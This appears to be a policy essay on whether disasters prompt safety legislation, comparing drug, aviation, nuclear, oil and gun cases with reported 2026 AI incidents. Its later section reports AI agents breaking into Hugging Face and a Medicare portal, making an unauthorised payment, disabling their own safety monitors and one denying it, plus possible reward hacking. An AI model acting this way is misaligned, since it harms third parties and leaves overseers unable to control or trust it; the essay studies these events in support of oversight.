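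The company's owner, Samuel Massengill, denied responsibility, saying that no one could have foreseen the deaths. DeLeo and colleagues note that such claims can shift blame from human failure to chance. Massengill's claim was weak because medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. But selling an untested drug was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Ballentine writes that the agency would have had no legal power to recover it if the label had said "solution". Reformers could therefore blame the law as well as the company.

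The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, had already been campaigning for a stronger law, and the agency had put together an exhibition of harmful but legal products, which a reporter named "The American Chamber of Horrors". Campbell now used the deaths to make his case in public. A bill had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to the FDA's *Part II*, although legislators had settled most of their disagreements about it by 1937.

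President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. It required manufacturers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had added this requirement because of the poisonings. Ballentine says that the deaths "hastened" the act, which implies that some version might have passed without them, so the accident's clearest effect was on the content of the law.

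### Thalidomide and a fading bill

The 1962 drug amendments began with hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 on medicines he considered overpriced and misleadingly advertised, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. His bill was losing momentum by the summer of 1962.

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, had by then caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had largely escaped because an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, used the 1938 law to hold up the manufacturer's application while she asked for better safety data. In July 1962, Kefauver told the press about the drug to revive his bill, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Mintz's *Washington Post* story of 15 July, reprinted in *Morton Mintz, NF ’64*, made Kelsey famous.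 Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

Americans were shocked to learn that the manufacturer had already given out more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets as "experimental" supplies, which reached about 20,000 patients. Doctors had no legal duty to tell patients that the drug was experimental. The FDA linked 17 American births to thalidomide. Seidman counts ten in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, including only births to mothers who took pills from domestic sources in the first three months of pregnancy.

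Kefauver was a policy entrepreneur in Kingdon's sense, and his bill changed a good deal before it became law. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* reports that its price controls were dropped. The FDA drafted new provisions on drug testing in direct response to thalidomide. The best-known requirement, that manufacturers prove a drug works before selling it, came from Kefauver's older concern about patients wasting money. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, so the disaster helped pass a requirement aimed at a different problem.

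### Aircraft, reactors and tankers

On 30 June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. They were flying outside the airspace that controllers monitored, where pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. No company was obviously to blame, and the remedy was expensive because it required more radar, more controllers and a single authority over civil and military traffic. Edward Curtis, an adviser to President Dwight Eisenhower, had been studying the problem since February. In 1957 he recommended a new agency, and Congress created a temporary board to modernise the airways.

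Military jets then collided with airliners in April and May 1958, killing 49 and 12 people. Senator Mike Monroney introduced a bill for an independent Federal Aviation Agency the day after the May collision, and Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. Congress had gone almost two years after the Grand Canyon collision without creating the agency, then created it within about three months of the May collision, although histories often credit the Grand Canyon collision alone. This fits research by O'Donovan, cited by DeLeo and colleagues, which found that single accidents rarely create an opportunity for policy change and that experience with a problem has to accumulate.

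The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 killed nobody at the time. Its main institutional result was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that the nuclear industry set up that December. INPO inspects power plants, grades them and circulates lessons from near misses like the one at Davis-Besse. As the title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, suggests, the operators had a strong reason to cooperate, because a second accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them.

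The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could embarrass a badly run company but couldn't close its reactors. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much success. In 1987, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The industry's self-regulation probably worked as well as it did because a public regulator could enforce safety when INPO couldn't. An AI accident could lead frontier developers to found a similar body, but without a public regulator to back it, a company could ignore its findings or leave.

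The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The grounding killed no one, but viewers across the country saw pictures of oiled animals on a wild coast. Birkland suspects that the same spill twenty years earlier, before broadcasters could send such pictures in real time, might have had less influence.

Congress had been arguing over oil-spill liability since the 1970s. One of the main obstacles was that shipping and oil interests wanted a federal law to preempt stricter state laws. In 1986, Congress created a clean-up fund but did not authorise anyone to spend the money. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the Oil Pollution Act passed the Senate by 99 to 0 and the House by 360 to 0, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990. It required new tankers to have double hulls, made spillers pay more, put the fund into operation,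 and let states keep their stricter rules. DeLeo and colleagues treat the spill as a clear example of an event that broke a deadlock.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the most recent case. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, faulty data from a single sensor led flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the successor to the 1958 agency, had done much of the plane's certification work.

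No bill to tighten this system was close to passing, and Congress had expanded manufacturers' role in certification 24 days before the first crash. After that crash, the FAA told pilots how to handle the fault and let the plane keep flying. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act only in December 2020, 21 months after the second crash. The act gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It passed as part of a large spending bill, the route that Ed Mills suggested for AI rules in 2027.

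| Accident | Harm | Draft law beforehand | What followed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 deaths | General food and drug bill, stalled for five years | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 8 months |
| Thalidomide, US publicity in July 1962 | Over 10,000 babies with birth defects worldwide | Bill on drug prices and advertising, losing momentum | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
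| Grand Canyon collision, 1956 | 128 deaths | No bill for a new agency, but a study under way | Federal Aviation Act, August 1958 | 26 months |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No immediate deaths | No major safety bill close to passing | INPO, a private body, December 1979 | 9 months |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | 11 million gallons of oil | Liability bills, deadlocked since the 1970s | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 17 months |
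| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | 346 deaths | None close to passing; a new law had just loosened oversight | Aircraft certification act, December 2020 | 26 months from the first crash |

The number of deaths poorly predicts the speed or strength of the response. An oil spill that killed no one in the grounding led to a stronger law than two crashes that killed 346 people. For the three fastest statutes, a bill was already waiting when the accident happened. The aviation laws had no such bill, and each took more than two years. Six hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but one would expect this pattern if drafting and bargaining take up most of the time.

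### Disasters that changed little

A larger oil disaster later led to much less legislation. On 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and releasing more than ten times as much oil as the *Exxon Valdez*. The House passed a drilling-safety bill that July by 209 to 193, but the Senate never did. The Interior Department tightened its own rules and reorganised its drilling regulator, and Congress later passed a law on how to spend the fines. Congress did not change the $75 million statutory cap on a company's liability for damages. The company responsible was as easy to identify as in 1989 and the pictures were as bad, but the parties had come to disagree sharply about drilling.

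COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, according to *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, which argues that governments have done surprisingly little to prevent another pandemic. Stockpiles of protective equipment and better indoor air would be cheap compared with another pandemic. The harm was enormous, but the pandemic unfolded slowly, its origin was disputed and it became a partisan issue.

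Gun violence offers much better evidence because there have been enough shootings to study statistically. In December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later, a proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. In later Gallup polls, as many as 92% of respondents supported checks on all sales.

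Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested whether mass shootings change how state legislators vote. The Giffords Law Center, which campaigns against gun violence, had rated more than 15,000 firearm bills from all 50 states as weakening, strengthening or not affecting gun control. Chen and Kappelman combined these ratings with votes from 2011 to 2022 to give each of 14,585 legislators a yearly score for how restrictive or permissive they were on guns.

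Their main comparison covered 53 shootings, each with at least four people murdered in a public place, and the 90 legislators who represented the districts where they happened. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much two groups change over the same period:

effect = (change among affected legislators) − (change among unaffected legislators)

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affect everyone, such as the parties moving apart. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without a shooting. Chen and Kappelman checked the years before each shooting and found no sign that the groups were already diverging.

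The estimated effect was 0.024 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.105 to 0.152. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.732, so the interval excludes average shifts larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction. The result was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for legislators up to 100 miles away, for school shootings, and for shootings with nine or more deaths.

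Interviews with five California legislators suggest a reason. One Republican recalled being told that each tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars, the amount needed to defend the seat afterwards. Chen and Kappelman couldn't confirm the threat, but found that this legislator posted nothing about firearms policy for 181 days after the shooting.

The method measures only the extra effect of a shooting in or near a legislator's own district, so it would miss any shift that Sandy Hook caused equally in every legislator in the country. It also measures only positions on bills that reach a vote, though a shooting might instead change which bills get that far. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found in 2020 that a mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a state by about 15% over the following year. But the increase in enacted laws came in Republican-controlled legislatures,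 and those laws loosened gun restrictions.

Even federal gun law has changed somewhat. Congress passed a modest law with some Republican support a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022. Among other things, the law strengthened background checks on buyers under 21, but its supporters had to leave out universal checks.

### Why famous cases mislead

Lists of famous safety laws suffer from selection bias because they leave out the disasters that no law followed. Suppose an industry has 100 serious accidents, and ten of them lead to a new law within two years. A historian who studies those ten laws will find an accident behind every one, but the chance that the next accident leads to a law is only 10%. Even that figure overstates the effect of accidents, because some laws would have passed anyway. If 6% of comparable two-year periods with no accident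 also produce a law, an accident raises the chance by four percentage points. These numbers are invented. Most industries have no reliable count, partly because nobody keeps a record of disasters that didn't lead to laws.

John McKinney's record after the Sandy Hook shooting is weaker evidence that shootings change legislators' positions than it first appears. McKinney, the Republican leader in the Connecticut Senate, represented the town. He told his caucus that he would work with the Democrats, and he helped to pass a strict gun law. His score moved towards restriction, from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.997 in 2013. But when Chen and Kappelman assigned shootings to legislators at random, they found shifts that large just as often among legislators with no shooting in their district. Most of McKinney's change also appears in his 2012 score, and the shooting took place only two weeks before the end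 of that year.

Six of the 53 shootings had individually significant effects. Chance alone would produce two or three at the usual 5% threshold, so a few of the six may be real, but the effects were in different directions and most were based on one to three legislators. A writer who selected two or three of these shootings could argue persuasively either that mass shootings lead to gun control or that they prevent it.

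The cases in the table have the same weakness, since they were included because regulation changed after the accident. They can't tell us how often accidents lead to such changes, but they can still show how an accident contributes when it does, especially where there is a record of what a bill contained before and after it.

### What the successful cases share

Every accident in the table happened in an industry that already had a federal regulator, which helped even before Congress acted. FDA staff collected the evidence in 1937 and drafted clauses in 1962, and Congress could give new powers to an organisation that already had inspectors. The 1958 aviation law created a new agency, but largely by reorganising the functions of existing ones. A bill to license frontier AI models would have to settle who issues the licences as well as what the rules are, giving opponents one more provision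 to oppose.

Most of the cases had sympathetic victims and an identifiable culprit. Children died in 1937, and thalidomide injured babies. Massengill, Exxon and Boeing were easy to blame. But Three Mile Island had no visible victims, and the Grand Canyon collision had no clear culprit. Both features were also present in cases where reform failed. The victims at Sandy Hook included young children, and the killer was known. But because he was an individual, opponents of gun control could blame his mental health or the school's security. Having a culprit helps a proposed law most when the law would have constrained that culprit.

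Of the features these cases share, weak partisan division best distinguishes them from the gun debate. The 1962 and 1990 laws passed without any votes against, whereas the 2010 drilling bill and the 2013 background checks split the parties. Having a bill ready also helps, but Congress had old proposals for background checks in 2013 too. Unanimous votes can be misleading, however. Members who had blocked oil-spill bills for years may have voted yes in 1990 because opposing one had become embarrassing. If so, weak partisan division is partly a result of the accident as well as a condition for passing a law.

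Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that interest groups often mobilise after an event, some to widen the debate and others to contain it. Advocates of regulation have to act while people are still alarmed, and opponents gain from delay, because attention gradually moves from the victims to the costs of the remedy. A commission of inquiry can help advocates by turning an accident into a detailed proposal, or help opponents by reporting after public attention has faded.

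### Are laws made after disasters bad laws?

Advocates who move quickly after a disaster may pass a bad law. Critics of such laws say that legislators act before they understand the problem, and that they focus on preventing a repeat of the last accident at the expense of everything else. The economist Sam Peltzman made the most influential argument of this kind, against the 1962 drug amendments.

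Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had marketed before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened under the old law, he fitted a model to the years 1948 to 1962:

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

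Here *n* is the number of new drugs in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold, *P* measures spending on doctors, and *N* is the number of drugs already developed. *X* and *P* indicate how large a market companies expected, and *N* indicates how much of it existing drugs already filled. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman attributed the whole gap to the amendments.

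Fewer new drugs might be a good thing if the missing ones were ineffective. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors into buying ineffective drugs, sales should have fallen as the doctors found out. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later, found little difference, and concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. In Seidman's summary, the law saved consumers roughly $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300 million to $400 million through the loss of new drugs and information, and about $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss was therefore $250 million to $350 million a year, which Peltzman equated to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

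At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA replied that the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962. New drugs had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, but Peltzman's model already accounted for almost all of that fall. The agency also said that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed stable for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the agency's criteria were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that he name one valuable drug Americans were missing. This was a poor test, because Peltzman's argument was largely about drugs that no company had developed.

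Peltzman's treatment of waste is easier to attack. He assumes that doctors learn within about four years whether a drug works, but a doctor who sees patients recover may credit a pill that did nothing. The 1962 law ordered the FDA to review the effectiveness of drugs it had approved since 1938. By 1984 the agency had acted on 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them, nearly a third, ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing some of these for decades. This suggests that Peltzman underestimated what the law saved, though it doesn't make up for the new drugs that never reached the market. His model of innovation also rests on only 15 years of data, and he left the law's effects on safety to a separate study.

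The pharmacologist William Wardell made the criticism that most affected the FDA. He compared individual drugs in Britain and the United States and concluded that American patients had lost more than they gained from the stricter system. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official distrusted whatever companies told him. The agency then began to remove bottlenecks, and in 1974 Wardell told the Senate that it had improved markedly. Some of the damage had come from how officials applied the law, and they could correct that without the law being repealed. But the comparison with Britain sometimes favoured the slower system. Practolol, a heart drug that Peltzman had mentioned was available in Britain but not in the United States, turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal lining, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in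 the mid-1970s.

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes another criticism of the 1962 law, from Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say that legislators used thalidomide as an excuse for rules that would have done little or nothing about it. This is fair as a criticism of the effectiveness requirement, but it overlooks the rules on drug trials. Thalidomide had reached American patients through trials. Under the new law, companies had to submit a testing plan to the FDA, which could stop a trial, and patients had to give informed consent.

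The drug laws were also less rushed than their dates suggest. Congress had spent five years on the 1938 bill and three on Kefauver's. But bills prepared before a disaster have the weakness that they were written for a different problem. An AI bill written to deal with chatbots, for example, might pass after a cyberattack and contain little about security.

A law prompted by one accident can help against different dangers later if it gives officials a general power. Congress was responding to a poisonous solvent in 1938, but the law it passed let the FDA demand evidence of safety for any new drug. More than twenty years later, Kelsey used that authority against a drug that endangered unborn children, a risk that the 1938 debate had not been about. Narrower rules are less useful against new dangers. Much of the 2020 aviation act concerns how the FAA certifies a design, but in January 2024 a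 panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. The double hulls that Congress required after the *Exxon Valdez* spill protect a tanker that runs aground, but they were no use when a well blew out beneath a drilling rig.

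## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. Agents are AI programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. A bill on advanced AI was already waiting in Congress, much as food and drug reform had been in 1937 and oil-spill liability in 1989. Over the next three months, OpenAI disclosed many more incidents, and a researcher left Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. By early December, the US had not enacted a comprehensive federal AI law.

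It is too early to call that a failure. Of the earlier accidents, only thalidomide led to a statute within five months of making the news, and both aviation laws took more than two years. But the 2026 incidents have already had visible effects on some stages of lawmaking and very little effect on others.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare statistics portal |
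| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face; OpenAI discloses it by 22 July |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, publishes his warning |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the Australian agency about the June breach |
| 16 September | OpenAI sets out a voluntary reporting framework, with six cases |
| 24 September | By now the Medicare breach is public, and Australia's prime minister has raised it at the United Nations |
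| 20 October | OpenAI discloses that two agents weakened its safety monitoring that month |
| 10 November | Australia announces plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

### How long disclosure took

The Hugging Face breach became public fairly quickly. OpenAI had described it by 22 July (Underhill 2026, *OpenAI AI Models Breach Hugging Face During Security Test*), and a week later the company said that other services had suffered breaches too (Moon 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face*).

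The Medicare breach took far longer to discover and report. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) follows the case through emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent got into a statistics portal and took files, some of them not public. OpenAI's security team had a record of this by 12 August, after reviewing past test and training runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

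The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency dealt with it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. That makes about 92 days in all, and 83 of them passed before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. OpenAI may not have known about the breach for up to 54 of those 83 days, but for at least 29 it had a record of the breach and had not told the agency.

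*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 other cases by mid-October, most of them from May or June, and had discovered or disclosed most of them months late. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website without permission. In another, a model made a payment from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had sent notices about misaligned agent activity to over 100 organisations by 26 September.

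On 3 and 6 October, agents doing routine coding work for OpenAI disabled or weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour, and one then denied it. OpenAI published both cases about two weeks later, on the 20th, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company may have become quicker at reporting, or cases inside its own software may be easier to find.

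The Medicare breach was not a focusing event in Birkland's strict sense, because policymakers and the public did not learn of it at the same time. OpenAI knew at least four weeks before the agency, and the agency knew about two weeks before the public. The tabled messages show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

### Harm and blame

No deaths or injuries are known. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct effects as minor, though he called the incident "completely unacceptable". Unlike the *Exxon Valdez* spill, a copied file of health statistics gives television crews nothing to film, and few people can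 tell whether it affected them.

Responsibility was easier to establish than in most accidents because OpenAI published the evidence against itself. Australian anger centred on the company's silence. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) described officials as furious about the delay, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed.

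The technical cause was less clear. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thought that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating. If an automated scoring program misses the cheating, it still rewards the result, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. OpenAI said in October that it had no satisfying explanation for the weakened monitoring. The agents might have gone too far in following their instructions, or its models might have a tendency to evade monitoring. Legislators could reasonably leave the company to correct agents that take instructions too far, but a model that evades monitoring would give them a much better reason to demand outside tests.

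The incidents also show a limit of the most common proposal for frontier rules, which is to test models before release. The agents that breached Hugging Face and Medicare were running inside OpenAI, before or apart from any release to the public. A licence that applied only when a model went on sale would not have stopped them. Congress would have to regulate how companies contain models during their own tests. Representative Subramanyam wanted new language in the FRONTIER Act to fill this gap.

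### What moved in Washington

Coxon's warning got a bigger response from Congress than the July breach had, although it involved no system failure. He had left Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, and wrote that people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days and led three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to support a single bill.

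A resignation is an unusual focusing event because it shows what some experts believe but not whether they are right. Unlike the breaches, this one became known to everyone at once, had a named and sympathetic messenger, and needed no technical explanation. Coxon also blamed the whole industry for ignoring the "civilizational stakes" of its race, as Chivers (2026) reported in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. That criticism points towards rules for every frontier developer, whereas OpenAI could settle a complaint about its slow emails by apologising.

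The breaches probably made the warning more credible. The researcher predicted that companies would lose control of AI, and one of them had lost control of its agents two months earlier. The collisions before the 1958 aviation law may have had a similar cumulative effect.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days. Their proposals differed. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican who had introduced it with him, said "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee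 to study the problem before Congress chose a remedy.

One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because it would save the member's staff from learning about AI. Support for a committee is therefore weak evidence of how many votes a strict law would get.

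The House also had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson used the floor time for a narrow bill on data centres. Democrats spoke of acting in 2027 if they won. In *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (2026), Carson, a former congressman who helps to lead Public First, urged Congress to listen "before it's too late". Advocates like him were doing what Kingdon expected of policy entrepreneurs, but Congress couldn't vote on a bill during a recess.

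President Trump said he had no concerns about the danger the researchers described. He took the advice of technology executives such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and urged the industry to police itself, The Korea Times reported. His administration did more abroad than at home. After a summit with China in September, it announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for an attack by the other, but it places no duty on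 the company that built the agent.

### Australia's response

Within seven weeks of the breach becoming public, Australia promised an AI safety regulator. Albanese released the findings of a government review and plans for further protections on 10 November, according to The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the planned regulator as a direct response to the June breach.

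The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own response. The government had rehearsed its procedures for malicious attacks, and staff who weren't sure whether this was a new kind of incident did not raise its wider implications early. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), the review made 18 recommendations, including reporting duties for misaligned behaviour and possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

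The breach clearly contributed to this, but the government may have been moving already. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and left out the mandatory guardrails that ministers had once proposed, so the government's position changed within a year. Information Age says the breach gave ministers "more fuel" for a 2027 safety law, which suggests they were already planning one. Ministers were also under pressure over data centres, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) said the new laws were expected to cover those too.

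A promise was easier to make in Australia than in the United States for several reasons. The Labor Party had a majority in the lower house and a prime minister who wanted to act, so it mainly needed allies in the Senate. The victim was the government itself, the company was foreign, and no Australian leader had an obvious reason to protect OpenAI. That could change if the government follows the review, which recommends encouraging frontier developers to set up research and training in Australia so that the government has more leverage over them. A developer with laboratories and staff in the country would have more to lose from defying a regulator, but it could also threaten to move them elsewhere.

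Australia has so far reached the agenda stage, and a proposal is on the way. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and the regulator's strength will be unclear until parliament has a bill.

### Waymo and the freeways

The next day, California responded much more forcefully to a smaller incident. It barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

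The state didn't need a new law for this, because driverless cars operate in California under permits that the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend. In October 2023 the department suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It also accused Cruise of withholding video of the accident, which Cruise disputed. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service the following year.

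A permit also lets officials match the remedy to the problem. A week after the freeway ban, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is right, taking them all off the road might have led to more deaths. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, there was no similar permit for American officials to restrict, so the government could only try to persuade the company or pass a law.

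California's legislature told the department to write rules for driverless cars in 2012, before any company ran a robotaxi service, so accidents had little to do with how the state got this power. Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, supported the bill because it wanted clear legal permission to use public roads. Frontier AI developers can already train and release models without a permit, so a permit system offers them much less. They might still want one to replace conflicting state laws, or to reassure customers after a breach.

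### Other reasons for the attention

Electricity bills, job worries and the election could explain why voters are paying more attention to AI just as well as the rogue agents do. The evidence that the rogue agents influenced Congress is stronger, because lawmakers said what they were reacting to. In the week of Coxon's post, they talked about kill switches, pauses and catastrophic risks. If job losses had been the main cause, we would expect proposals for retraining or limits on layoffs. The timing also fits, since the calls for action began within days of the warning, and neither electricity prices nor the job market changed abruptly that week.

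The election was eight weeks away and probably made the response louder. Democrats such as Representative Joe Morelle used the warning to attack Republicans for having done nothing. Australia provides a rough check. It had no national election due until 2028 and its government still promised a regulator, so an election can't be necessary for that kind of response. Australia is less helpful for judging the role of electricity, because data centres were a political problem there too.

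Improving capabilities are a different sort of rival explanation, because they could cause both the incidents and the attention. More capable agents can break into more systems, which is why PM&C expects more incidents, and the same progress made people anxious about AI. Incidents and attention would then rise together even if a particular incident changed nobody's mind. To isolate the effect of an incident, a researcher would need places that faced the same technology but did not have the same incident. Comparing Australia with a similar country whose government had no breach of its own would be a start, although news of the Medicare case also reached other countries.

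### Which incidents get counted

Most public records of AI harm depend on journalists. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, collects reports that people submit, largely news stories, and human editors sort them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. More harm and more reporters covering AI may each explain some of that increase.

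Harms that nobody writes about go unrecorded. The Medicare breach stayed out of the news for three months because only OpenAI could have seen it. A person denied a loan because of a faulty model may never learn that a model was involved. Slow, scattered harms like these are the closest AI equivalent to black lung, and it is just as hard to get legislators to notice them.

Company disclosures have a different bias. The number of incidents that a company publishes is roughly

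published = *N* × *d* × *p*

where *N* is how many occur, *d* is the share the company detects, and *p* is the share of those it chooses to publish. Suppose that 100 incidents occur in a year, and a company detects 30% of them and publishes half. The public sees 15. If the company then improves its monitoring to catch 60% and publishes 80% of those, the public sees 48. Its record looks three times worse although its models behave exactly as before. These figures are invented, but the problem applies to OpenAI's 19 cases. May and June may look bad because the company searched those months thoroughly, or because it had not yet found the cases from later ones. OpenAI has also blocked models from the live internet during training and testing since then, which may have reduced the real number.

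A company that searches hard for incidents and publishes them therefore takes more blame than one that does neither. OpenAI calls its September policy a "voluntary misalignment reporting framework", and in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* the company itself sets out which examples it will report. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, described the process as a new way of reporting safety issues internally. Other developers have since disclosed similar incidents, but any of them can stop when the publicity becomes too damaging. A legal duty to report would remove that choice and make companies' records easier to compare.

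Much then depends on how an incident is defined. Under California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, most categories of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The Medicare breach would probably not qualify, because it injured nobody. The October case in which an agent denied weakening its monitoring comes closer, but OpenAI could argue that this did not increase catastrophic risk. The duty that PM&C recommends considering would cover misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents, and its wording does not require an injury.

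Reports can also reach officials without reaching voters. Under SB 53, the public will see only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027. Reports to officials may still be enough to improve safety. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain in the same way about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other airlines' pilots. The FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1976, with NASA collecting the reports so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. The scheme has helped correct hazards ever since, mostly without press coverage. A similar scheme for AI would help engineers more than campaigners, who need incidents that the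 public can see.

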